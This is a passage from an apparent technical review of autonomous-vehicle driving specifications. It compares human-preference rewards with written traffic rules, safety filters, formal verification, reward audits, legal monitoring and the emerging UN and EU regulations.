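People in these studies judged whether driving was reasonable, not whether it was legal. Two examples from the DriveJudge data resemble the van scene. Annotators approved of a car that crossed a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck, and disapproved of one that stayed in the opposite lane too long. This suggests that many people would accept CROSS if it were brief. The manoeuvre could still be illegal, and a measure that matches such judgements more closely may reward more law-breaking.

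A measure can also agree with people fairly often and still lack a basic legal rule. EPDMS has a term for traffic lights, but none of DriveJudge's seven rules covers them. Annotators marked a clip of a car running a red light as unreasonable, but DriveJudge can give such a clip a low score only if the car also breaks one of those rules.

Agreement is an even weaker guide to safety, because it counts every pair equally. In one Reasonable Crowd pair, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 chose the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook, which ranks harm to people first, gave the same result, but logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the collision with the pedestrian as better. That error lowered the random forest's agreement score no more than a mistake about a slightly wide turn would have, and the random forest still had the highest overall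 agreement. The dataset's creators say the rulebook is arguably better than the random forest in this respect, even though it agrees with people less often.

Raters also cannot see small risks. If a manoeuvre causes a crash once in 1,000 attempts, 999 of 1,000 videos of it will show nothing wrong. Crashes are so rare that a policy could crash ten times as often as human drivers and still look faultless in almost every clip of a few seconds.

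## Learned preferences held inside written rules

A model that usually agrees with people can still misjudge the most serious cases, so engineers often write the most important rules by hand and use human data to decide what those rules leave open. They can fit the weights in a written formula, learn the rules themselves from recordings, or run a fixed check on a learned planner's output. These three methods give very different guarantees.

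### Weights inside a fixed formula

*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of signal temporal logic that gives positive weights to the parts of a formula. Each weight multiplies a robustness value before the operators take the smallest or largest value as usual. The "always" and "eventually" operators have a separate weight for each moment.

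An engineer writes the formula, and people's answers set only the weights. Suppose the formula for the van scene requires the car to stay at least one metre from people, obey the solid-line rule with its exception for stationary vehicles, and be delayed by less than 60 seconds. The line rule's robustness is +∞ when the car complies and −∞ when it does not, so the rule has no effect on the ranking of trajectories that obey it. The delay rule's robustness is the unused share of the 60 seconds. The expected delay is 45 seconds if the car waits and 6 seconds if it passes.

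| Trajectory | Clearance | Delay | Result, equal weights | Result, delay weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| CROSS | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| SQUEEZE | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

With equal weights, WAIT ranks first, and with a delay weight of 0.2, CROSS does. Lowering the weight makes delay matter more because "and" keeps the smallest weighted value. Raters can therefore decide whether WAIT or CROSS ranks first, but they can't move SQUEEZE out of last place.

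Multiplying a number by a positive weight does not change its sign, and the sign of a minimum or maximum depends only on the signs of its inputs. The weighted result therefore has the same sign as the unweighted one, so a compliant trajectory scores above zero and a rule-breaking one scores below zero, whatever the weights are.

The argument holds only if compliant trajectories score strictly above zero. A stop-sign rule that requires a speed of exactly zero scores at most zero, even for a perfect stop, so Karagulle and colleagues replace that requirement with a yes-or-no condition.

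The guarantee also does not cover how trajectories are ranked when all of them break a rule. Suppose an oncoming lorry rules out CROSS and the expected wait grows to 90 seconds, so WAIT breaks the delay rule with a robustness of −0.5. With a weight of 0.5 on clearance and 1 on delay, WAIT scores −0.5 and SQUEEZE −0.35, so the car squeezes past the person. The same weights rank WAIT above CROSS in the original scene, so they could come from raters who preferred to wait. To prevent the squeeze, an engineer could keep delay out of the formula or rank the rules for cases where every candidate breaks one.

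### Testing the weighted formula on people

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes. In the first, the car had to stop before a stop sign without reversing. In the second, it had to keep below a speed limit and stay short of a crossing until a pedestrian had left it. For each scene, the researchers simulated 100 compliant trajectories and made 50 pairs with differences large enough for people to see. Eight people aged 25 to 35 chose the trajectory they preferred in each pair.

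To fit one person's weights, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of weights between 0 and 1 and chose the set that ordered the most pairs as the person had. Larger weights are unnecessary because scaling them down to this range doesn't change the order of the trajectories. The researchers fitted the weights on 35 pairs and tested them on the other 15, repeating this for ten random splits. They also tried adjusting the weights gradually by following the slope of a smoothed formula. For comparison, they trained a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on general features of the car's movement and the unweighted robustness.

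| Method | Test accuracy, stop sign | Test accuracy, crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted formula, gradual adjustment | 72.4% | too slow to finish |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

With only eight participants, these differences do not show that the formula predicts preferences better than the other methods, but they suggest that the safety guarantee does not reduce accuracy much. Some of the errors come from inconsistent answers. Participants answered the stop-sign questions twice, and all the methods did worse for people who were less consistent.

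The methods differed much more on pairs in which one trajectory broke the stop-sign rule. When the researchers trained the comparison models on one participant's answers about compliant trajectories, Bradley–Terry ranked the compliant trajectory higher in only 40% of 100 such pairs, and the support vector machine in 31%. After training on 50 additional pairs that included violations, they reached 87% and 100% on the remaining 50. The weighted formula scored 100% in both tests, as the proof guarantees. The support vector machine's perfect score on 50 pairs does not rule out errors on others.

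Fifty questions could overwhelm participants, so Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, had software choose each question by how much the answer should reveal about the weights. Participants watched a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre in a driving simulator. The fitted formula matched 94% of the answers used for fitting and 79% of new ones, or 86% of new ones where the model's confidence was high.

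Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, replaced random search with exact optimisation. They removed the parts of the formula that cannot affect a given trajectory's result, then took logarithms to turn products of weights into sums that standard optimisation software can handle. They tested the method on a simulated robot and on Formula 1 races. After learning from three earlier races at Monza, it correctly ordered 85.0% of driver pairs for the 2025 race, excluding drivers who did not finish. Random search averaged 84.8%, so finding better weights made little difference there. Writing the formula is still the harder task, because it requires someone who knows both the subject and temporal logic.

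### Learning the rules from recordings

Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025), in *FLoRA*, learn the formula as well as the numbers in it. They start with 63 conditions, such as whether the car is in a slow lane, and 20 requirements on the planned driving, such as staying on the drivable area. Each of these 83 building blocks gives a value between −1 for clearly false and 1 for clearly true. A network then assembles them into rules:

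1. For each building block, it chooses between "always", "eventually" and no time operator.
2. It joins the results in pairs with "and" or "or", and can put "not" in front of either.
3. It joins all the pairs into one formula with more "and"s and "or"s.

During training, the software treats each choice as a weighted mixture of the options, so it can gradually adjust the weights, along with thresholds such as the highest comfortable acceleration. After training, it keeps the option with the largest weight for each choice and simplifies the formula into rules of the form "if this condition holds, the car must do that".

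Training raises the formula's score on recorded human driving. But the recordings contain no examples labelled as bad, so the easiest way to get a perfect score is a formula that is always true, such as "the car is in its lane or it is not". To counter this, Xiong and colleagues tighten the thresholds slightly and increase the weight of "and" relative to "or" after every update. If a rule is useful, training on recordings that satisfy it counteracts further tightening. In tests on car-following scenes, none of the rules were trivial when both measures were used at suitable strengths, but all were trivial when either was removed.

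The full system has 124 rules. One requires comfortable driving whenever the time to collision is safe, which leaves the car free to brake hard in an emergency. Xiong and colleagues used the rules on nuPlan to choose among 15 candidate trajectories at a time:

| Scorer | Recorded traffic | Traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Expert-written rules | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Neural scoring model | 0.79 | 0.81 |

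When a different program proposed the candidates, the advantage over the expert rules grew to 0.06 in both kinds of traffic. These are good results for rules that people can read, but the scorers received the other vehicles' recorded movements for the next four seconds, information that no car has on the road. The scores also come from nuPlan's written formula, not from people.

FLoRA does not guarantee lawful driving, because it treats everything in the recordings as correct. Under another of its rules, a car above the speed limit must at some point be overtaking, so speeding is acceptable while overtaking. Xiong and colleagues present this as a sensible exception, but in most places the limit also applies to drivers who are overtaking. *Plan-R1* (2025) reports the same problem in two neural planners trained only on demonstrations, which broke the speed limit in a nuPlan scene where the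 recorded driver had done so.

Readable rules make such a habit easier to remove, because an engineer can delete the overtaking exception. But reading the rules will not reveal what they leave out. FLoRA can only combine building blocks that people have designed, so if none of them measures the gap to a person beside the car, FLoRA cannot learn a rule against SQUEEZE, however much data it has.

### A filter after a learned planner

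A safety filter lets the planner learn from any source and checks its output against a fixed rule. In the van scene, an RSS check would block SQUEEZE and allow WAIT or CROSS. If the filter's assumptions hold, the vehicle obeys the rule however badly the planner performs. The filter can also limit progress. If the planner always outputs SQUEEZE, the filter stops the car each time, and the car never gets past the van.

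Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured the benefit and the drawback of their filter in the CARLA simulator. The filter uses a simple lidar-based obstacle detector and its own braking rule instead of RSS. It brakes if the learned driving system, TransFuser++, misses an obstacle. To simulate a miss, the researchers recorded the system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present. They made ten runs of each kind.

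| Result | No filter | Braking filter | Filter with lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle beside lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle beside lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

The filter prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car in nine of ten runs in which the obstacle was not in its path. The experiment exaggerates the lost progress because each run ended once the car stopped, whereas a real car could have planned a route around the obstacle and driven on.

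Lane information from the learned system recovered most of the lost progress, because the filter could release the throttle instead of braking for an obstacle in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues argue that this preserves the formal guarantee, which covered only errors in detecting obstacles. It does, but the car loses some protection outside that guarantee. If the learned system misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane boundary, the original filter would still brake, while the new one might only slow down.

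In another test, a planner in nuPlan received the obstacle's position as feedback so that it could propose a new trajectory before the filter braked. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. The filter remains the final check, but the planner can find a way round the obstacle if it responds early enough.

A filter does not always reduce progress. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) builds one into a planner that starts from a random trajectory and refines it in steps. At each step, the filter limits how quickly the car may close the gap to another vehicle by changing only the car's speed, not its steering. On 68 nuPlan scenes in which the original planner had always crashed, the collision rate fell to 10.3%. The overall score rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on a standard set of scenes and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a hard one.

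The results depend heavily on how the filter intervenes. With a filter that could also steer, the collision rate on the 68 scenes stayed at 79%, and in one left turn the filter sent the car into the oncoming lane. Applying Ku and Lyu's own filter only once, after the planner had finished, gave a collision rate of 16.9%. Filtering against every nearby vehicle, instead of only those likely to come close, lowered the score on these scenes from 0.59 to 0.47 because the car became too cautious. The repeated correction takes five times as long as the original planner and allows only about two plans per second.

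*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) also reports gains in safety and progress. On 220 simulated routes, a layer that adjusts a learned planner's output reduced collisions from 117 to 97 and raised route completion by 15.8 percentage points. The layer includes a term for progress, so it does more than block unsafe output.

### When the fixed rule is wrong

The sign argument that keeps SQUEEZE last can also rank a sensible trajectory too low. If the engineer leaves out the exception for stationary vehicles, CROSS breaks the line rule, and the proof then implies that CROSS can never outrank WAIT while WAIT complies, even if every rater prefers CROSS.

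People do disagree with written rules in this way. In one Reasonable Crowd pair, all the annotators preferred a slight breach of the correct-side rule to a close pass. If that rule had been a fixed part of a weighted formula and the close pass had complied, their answers could not have changed the result. Karagulle and colleagues' studies could not reveal such a disagreement, because participants compared only compliant trajectories. A few questions comparing a compliant trajectory with a rule-breaking one would expose it, but someone would then have to decide whether the rule or the raters were wrong. DriveJudge avoids the problem by letting a learned model switch rules off, but it gives up the guarantee.

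### Frequent braking and hidden weaknesses

Overcautious safety filters also reduce progress outside driving. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tested filters in a simulated task where a planner had to reach a goal without touching a block or the walls. Two filters blocked many safe actions and kept the planner from reaching most goals. With a third filter, which had a better learned representation of danger, the planner avoided most of the contacts it made without a filter and reached just as many goals. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes drones that stayed safe but ran out of time, because a filter depends on the underlying controller to make progress.

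The evidence on abrupt driving is weaker. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, argues that filters can cause sudden manoeuvres and that frequent emergency braking increases the risk of a rear-end crash. This is plausible, but Bansal and colleagues' CARLA tests had no other traffic, so nothing could hit the car when it braked.

A filter can also hide how bad a policy is. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested its filter on a deliberately undertrained driving policy. Without the filter, the policy hit the road boundary an average of 7 to 29 times per run, depending on the scene, but with the filter on it never did. Collision counts alone would make this policy look safe, although it would be dangerous wherever the filter's assumptions failed. The survey therefore asks researchers to report what triggers a filter,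 how often it intervenes and how it affects progress and comfort.

A policy may also learn to rely on its filter, but this is less certain. The argument is that if the filter corrects every dangerous action before it does harm, the policy is never trained on the consequences and so does not learn to avoid such actions. *FAITH* (2026) provides the nearest measurements, though it trained policies on simulated control tasks, not driving. Policies trained with the filter's corrections adapted to them and earned more reward, while policies trained without the corrections tended to propose more unsafe actions. Training with a filter therefore helped while the filter was present. To test whether a driving policy depended on its filter, researchers would have to switch the filter off in simulation and compare the policy's collisions with those of a policy trained without one.

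## Methods for verifying a learned reward or a written rule set

Because a safety filter can hide a dangerous policy, a low collision count does not prove that the reward or rules behind the driving are sound. Verification has to answer three separate questions:

- Is the specification right? The rules or the reward should favour driving that is lawful and that people would approve of.
- Does the planner follow the specification?
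- Does the vehicle behave well on the road, with real sensors, brakes and weather?

In the van scene, an error in the rules, the planning software or the perception system can cause a failure on its own. If the rules omit clearance to people, a planner can follow them perfectly and still choose SQUEEZE. Even with the right rules, a software fault may lead the planner to choose SQUEEZE. A planner that correctly chooses CROSS can still pass too close if the person's position is estimated wrongly from the camera images.

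### Contradictions and gaps in written rules

Two rules conflict if they can apply at the same time but no driver could obey both. A contribution to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) defines the rules "if a, then b" and "if c, then d" as conflicting if a and c can both be true but b and d cannot.

An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and numerical conditions, can find conflicts between written rules. In an example from *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022), the solver found that a car on a highway on a workday had a maximum speed of 90 under one rule and 130 under another. The drafter can fix this by making one rule the default and letting the other override it. The solver can also look for gaps, such as a combination of vehicle, day and road that has no speed limit.

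Some conflicts involve more than two rules. Suppose the van stays for an hour, and the rules forbid crossing the line, require one metre of clearance to people and limit the delay to 60 seconds. WAIT satisfies the line and clearance rules, SQUEEZE satisfies the line and delay rules, and CROSS satisfies the clearance and delay rules. Each pair of rules can therefore be satisfied, but no trajectory satisfies all three, so a check that compared the rules in pairs would miss the conflict. The solver also needs the widths of the lane and the van, because the conflict disappears on a wide road.

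The number of combinations grows quickly, but a solver does not have to try them all. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) describes a check of nine highway rules with 2,304 possible cases. Earlier results settled most of them, so only 467 went to the solver. The check took about 80 seconds on a laptop and never had to consider more than three rules at once. It was especially good at finding mistakes in the formulas themselves, such as a sequence of events that could never happen.

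A priority order settles conflicts between rules, although *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* argues that the right order depends on the situation. A rule set without contradictions can still be wrong. For example, the rule that defines the oncoming lane as clear at 90 m contradicts no other rule but is dangerous in fast traffic. Lawyers therefore have to check what each rule means, and engineers have to test the formulas on scenes where people agree on the answer. Even small changes need these tests, because Chang and colleagues found that rewording one rule can change which trajectory ranks first.

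### Proving that a planner complies

In theorem proving, researchers write a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and a program checks every step of a proof that the model never breaks a rule. The proof covers every situation the model allows, including ones that nobody thought to test.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a car in a single straight lane never hits the car ahead. Their controller observes the traffic at least every T seconds. It may choose any acceleration a that still leaves room to brake after the next observation. If v is the car's speed and b is the braking it can always achieve, the distance it needs is

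v²/2b + (a/b + 1)(½ a T² + vT)

After subtracting the front car's stopping distance, the values from the first RSS example give 43 m, the same as RSS. RSS always assumes the hardest acceleration, whereas a is the acceleration the controller chooses, so a car that holds its speed needs only 35 m. The proof applies to trips of any length because every permitted choice leaves the car able to brake in time.

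Prebet and colleagues then examined a neural network that chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating. Their software searched the network's whole range of inputs for situations where its choice would break the proven condition. The search took 3.6 hours and found unsafe choices that led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default traffic.

The researchers also found that the simulator did not match its specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows the car, but in the simulator's supplied setup it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to that car. More generally, Sogokon and colleagues point out that a proof depends on the formula matching the meaning of the regulation and the model matching the real system.

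Engineers can test the second match by monitoring the software as it runs. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) studied the controller that steers a car along its planned trajectory in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Ishii proved that a simplified model of this controller reaches its target points within set tolerances, then ran the actual software in simulation and monitored whether it stayed within the model's assumptions. The software reached its targets to within about 0.2–0.4 m and 0.8 m/s. If a 0.4 m error were entirely sideways, CROSS could pass the person at 0.7 m instead of the planned 1.1 m, breaking a one-metre rule that its plan obeyed.

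### A pedestrian crossing on red

Reachability analysis checks each plan during the drive. It calculates every position other road users could reach over the next few seconds and tests whether the car could be in any of them at the same time.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, put a safety check between the planner and the controls. Their software takes the first part of the planner's trajectory and adds a fail-safe trajectory that brings the car to a safe state. The car may follow this combined trajectory only if the check finds no possible collision. As the car moves, the software looks for a new safe combination. If it finds none, the car follows the last verified fail-safe trajectory.

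In one test scene, a car drives at 13.8 m/s towards a junction. A pedestrian 20 m ahead, walking at 1.4 m/s, suddenly crosses on a red light. The software assumes that vehicles can brake at up to 8 m/s² and that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². A simplified calculation shows why the car can avoid a collision:

- Full braking stops the car in 13.8 / 8 = 1.7 seconds, over 13.8² / 16 = 11.9 m.
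- In that time, the pedestrian can move at most 3.3 m in any direction.
- Even if the pedestrian walked straight towards the car, 20 − 11.9 − 3.3 = 4.8 m would remain.

That margin has to cover measurement errors and the distance from the car's reference point to its front bumper. The software calculated its own fail-safe trajectory and checked it in 14 milliseconds.

The guarantee assumes that the sensors have detected the pedestrian and every other road user who matters, and that errors in measured position and speed stay within the limits used in the calculation. It also assumes that the system has recognised the pedestrian as a pedestrian, because the assumed acceleration depends on the type of road user. The guarantee does not cover someone hidden behind a parked van unless the software also allows for people it cannot see.

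The result also depends on grip and on how fast people can move. With the pedestrian acceleration from the RSS example, 2 m/s², the margin here shrinks to 2.7 m, little more than the distance from the middle of a car to its bumper. Assuming much faster movement everywhere would make the car very cautious, because the area that others could reach grows with time and can eventually block the whole road. The software therefore checks only a few seconds ahead and at first assumes that other road users obey the main traffic rules. It drops that assumption for anyone who breaks a rule.

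*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "legal safety" for the guarantee that a car never causes an accident while others drive legally. In critical scenes recorded in real city traffic, the car followed only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not account for other road users.

The same approach can cover rules unrelated to collisions. In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) check each planned trajectory against traffic rules written in signal temporal logic. If a trajectory would break a rule, their software finds the latest moment at which the car could still comply, keeps the plan up to that moment and replaces the rest. In tests on a real vehicle, the software repaired plans that would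 have broken the rule to stop at a stop line.

All of these checks examine a planner's output, so they also work for a planner trained on a learned reward. They can show that the planner obeys certain written rules, but not that the reward is right.

### Auditing a learned reward

A learned reward gives every trajectory exactly one number, so it cannot contradict itself or leave gaps the way rules can, but some of those numbers can be badly wrong. An auditor can look for such errors by taking pairs of trajectories in the same scene, one lawful and one clearly illegal, and counting how often the reward model scores the illegal one higher.

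The illegal trajectory must be one that no reasonable person would defend. Driving through a red light in front of crossing traffic is a good choice. CROSS is a poor choice wherever the law has an exception for stationary vehicles. The illegal trajectory should also have some feature that increases the reward, such as a shorter journey. Otherwise the lawful trajectory may score higher for reasons unrelated to the law.

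A reward model can predict preferences well and still fail this audit, as the Bradley–Terry model did in Karagulle and colleagues' stop-sign test when its training labels covered only compliant trajectories.

If the reward model errs on a share p of all such pairs, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random pairs is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the true error rate is 1%, an audit of 300 pairs has about a 5% chance of finding no errors. An audit of that size without an error therefore supports an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The upper limit on the error rate after n pairs without an error is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

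The limit applies only to the kinds of scenes the auditor sampled, and it is an average over all of them. If only 15 of the 300 pairs involve red lights, the error rate on red lights could still be as high as 18% even if the auditor finds no errors. To check a particular rule, an auditor needs enough pairs that test that rule.

### When a policy searches for the errors

Even a well-designed random audit stops being informative once a policy trains on the reward or a planner searches for the trajectory with the highest one. Suppose the reward model scores one illegal trajectory in 200 above every lawful alternative. It would still get through 300 random pairs without an error 22% of the time. Now suppose a planner's search in a single scene turns up 256 different illegal trajectories. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them outscores every lawful trajectory is

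1 − 0.995²⁵⁶ = 72%

and the planner will choose it. The share of errors among random trajectories has not changed, but the planner does not choose at random. Training has a similar effect over millions of simulated drives, because the policy repeats whatever earned a high reward.

An auditor can run the same kind of search, using software to alter a trajectory's path and speed in ways that raise its learned reward. A person or a separately written rule then checks the highest-scoring results for bad driving. In the van scene, the auditor might find that the reward model scores SQUEEZE highly if the car passes the person at walking pace.

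Finding a failure proves that the reward has a fault and gives the developer an example to label. Finding none is much weaker evidence and sets no limit on the error rate, because a harder search might find one. Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening reward, for example, failed only under hard search, so the auditor should search at least as hard as the developer's training or planning does.

Random sampling becomes useful again once training is over. The auditor can hold the policy fixed, draw random scenes and check how it drives in each. If it commits no violations in 300 scenes, the auditor can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below about 1% per scene. This result applies only to that policy and that kind of scene, so the auditor has to repeat the test after retraining.

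### Checking logs against the law

A run-time monitor checks a vehicle's behaviour against formalised traffic law. It needs only a record of the driving and the surroundings, so it works the same way for rule-based and learned planners.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, built a monitor that checks driving against Chinese traffic law. They split each legal article into a trigger, which limits the article to the situations it covers, and a judgement, which tests whether the vehicle complies. For following distance, the trigger applies when the vehicle is on the main carriageway of a highway, travelling below 100 km/h, with another vehicle ahead in its lane. The judgement then tests whether the gap exceeds 50 m.

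The 50 m figure comes from the law, but for vague articles the researchers had to choose thresholds, which they based on recordings of human driving. One article forbids driving on the line between lanes, but every lane change briefly requires it. In 99% of 1,753 complete lane changes, the vehicle was on the line for no more than 6 seconds, so the monitor reports a violation after 6 seconds.

Another article prohibits lane changes that impede vehicles in the new lane. Yu and colleagues counted a vehicle as impeded if it braked noticeably or moved out of its usual position in the lane. They then looked for the threshold in distance and speed difference that best separated lane changes with and without such a reaction. No threshold separated them cleanly, and the one they chose wrongly flagged 160 of the 767 lane changes they analysed and missed 8 violations.

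Thresholds based on ordinary driving make a monitor's reports easier to defend to the people accused of violations. However, they also treat common habits as legal because they are common, much as a reward fitted to recordings does. Most drivers in the data left less room when changing lanes than RSS requires, and the chosen threshold accepts many of those gaps.

Precise rules brought a different problem on congested highways, where the violation reports were accurate but a regulator who only counted them would learn more about the traffic than about the driver. There, 95% of the vehicles that the monitor checked for speed broke the rule, and 84% of those it checked for following distance were too close. The researchers blame congestion, which made it hard to keep to the minimum speed and the 50 m gap. One car was driving at 55.5 km/h where the minimum was 100 km/h.

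Yu and colleagues also installed the monitor in a self-driving truck and staged three violations on a test road. The monitor detected all three, and each check took about 1.3 milliseconds. But it got its information from the truck's own driving system, so if that system fails to detect a car ahead, the monitor cannot measure the gap and reports no violation. Researchers could estimate how many violations the monitor misses by using independent sensors or having people review a sample of the video.

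### Searching for violations in simulation

Logs contain only the situations a vehicle has encountered. Falsification is an automated search in simulation for situations in which a driving system breaks its specification. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 24 Chinese traffic laws and two versions of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

LawBreaker first lists the different ways of breaking each law. At a yellow light, for example, a car that has already reached the stop line may hesitate and then cross on red, or a car with room to stop may rush through. After each simulated drive, a robustness score measures how close the car came to each violation the search has not yet found. The software keeps the scenes in which the car came closest, changes details such as the weather and the positions and speeds of other road users, and runs the new versions.

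The search found violations of 14 of the 24 laws. An accident also occurred in 173 of the test cases, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with Apollo 6.0. The researchers attribute the difference to the newer version's more aggressive driving, which they link to its use of deep learning.

Guided search was only moderately better than random testing. The researchers compared the two in three scenes with both versions of Apollo, using 420 tests per run and four runs each. Guided search found an average of 16 to 25 of the 82 possible kinds of violation, and random testing found 15 to 24. The advantage of guided search ranged from less than 1 to about 5.

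Some of the violations depend on how the researchers wrote the formulas. The law allows cars to pass on a green light, but the formula requires them to start moving within two time steps. A car that stays at a green light therefore breaks the formula without doing anything this article of the law forbids, which is a mistake in the specification rather than in Apollo's driving.

LawBreaker also gave Apollo the exact positions of other road users, because Apollo's perception software was still under development, so the tests examined the planner and not the whole vehicle. The simulator's maps and sensors further limited which laws the researchers could test. They could express 37 of the 40 laws for vehicles on ordinary roads but test only 21, and they could test none of the 12 highway laws.

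The 173 accidents are useful for finding and repairing faults, but they do not show how often Apollo would crash, because the search was designed to find failures. For the same reason, a search that finds no violations does not show that violations are rare on the road.

### Miles without a violation

Only driving in ordinary traffic can measure how often a vehicle breaks the law there. If violations occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−rm). This falls to 5% when rm is about 3, so after m miles without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on r is about 3/m, as in the audit of pairs. Three million miles without a violation therefore support a limit of one per million miles. Supporting the same limit takes about 4.7 million miles if the vehicle commits one violation and 6.3 million if it commits two.

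This result holds for the software version that drove those miles, and for the same mix of roads, weather and traffic. If only 300,000 of the three million miles were at night, the upper limit on the violation rate at night is ten per million miles. If the monitor detects only half of the violations, a clean record supports an overall rate below two per million miles.

Measuring rare events such as crashes takes far more driving than measuring common violations such as speeding. Pek, Koschi and Althoff cite an estimate that self-driving vehicles would need 440 million km of testing to show, with 95% confidence, that they perform better than human drivers. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Road statistics are therefore practical for common violations, but evidence about rare crashes also has to come from proofs and simulation.

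A vehicle can also obey the law and still drive badly. For example, it could wait behind a stopped van for hours without breaking any rule about crossing the line or keeping clearance. A regulator could ask people to rate a random sample of the vehicle's journeys, including the long waits, to find out whether they accept how it drives.

### Evidence from the maker

The checks a regulator can carry out depend on what the manufacturer hands over, and so on what the regulator can legally demand.

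| Approach | Evidence from the maker | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Rule text, formulas and priorities | Whether the rules conflict or leave gaps, and whether lawyers accept the interpretation |
| Written rules | Parameters, such as braking and response times | How cautious the vehicle should be, and in which conditions a proof of compliance holds |
| Learned reward | Instructions to raters | What the raters had to judge, and which written rules shaped their answers |
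| Learned reward | Preference labels, with details of who gave them | Which situations and groups of people are missing, and how often raters disagreed |
| Learned reward | Reward model that the regulator can run | A limit on its error rate for random illegal pairs, and specific errors that a search finds |
| Both | Planner that the regulator can run in simulation | Situations in which it breaks the law, and its violation rate in random simulated scenes |
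| Both | Driving logs, with the software version and conditions | A limit on the rate of detectable violations for that version in those conditions |

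## What regulators require and how they have handled rule-breaking

Laws on automated driving regulate how a vehicle drives and what evidence its maker must supply. They leave the maker free to use a learned reward, written rules or both.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts with shared technical content. One is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose to put into national law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

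The binding text was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

Both texts require the system to obey traffic law and to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The maker must support this with a safety case, a documented argument that links safety claims to evidence. The maker tests the system in simulation, on a track and on the road. An approval authority or another designated assessor then reviews the safety case and checks whether the test scenarios cover the situations the maker should have foreseen.

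Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template forbids driving that causes a collision, but sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no technology. In the forum's session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch. China's representative described a national regulation that adds more detailed provisions. Guidance on interpreting the UN texts was still a draft, with more work due in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

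The average driver often breaks traffic rules, so a reward fitted to recordings of ordinary driving is poor evidence that a vehicle meets the standard of a careful and competent driver. Agreement with human raters is also insufficient, because raters sometimes approve of illegal manoeuvres. Written rules are better evidence of an intention to obey the law, but they do not show that the vehicle is as safe as a careful person. With either approach, the maker therefore needs evidence of how the vehicle drives.

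### EU Regulation 2022/1426

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets detailed requirements for fully automated vehicles that work in a set area, travel between fixed points or park themselves. They must obey the traffic rules of the country they drive in, keep suitable distances, avoid disrupting traffic and give the highest priority to protecting human life.

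These requirements resemble a rulebook in which only the top rank is settled. In the van scene, they rule out SQUEEZE because it endangers a person. WAIT disrupts traffic, and CROSS breaks a traffic rule wherever national law has no exception for stationary vehicles. The regulation does not rank these two problems, although its wording on traffic rules is firmer.

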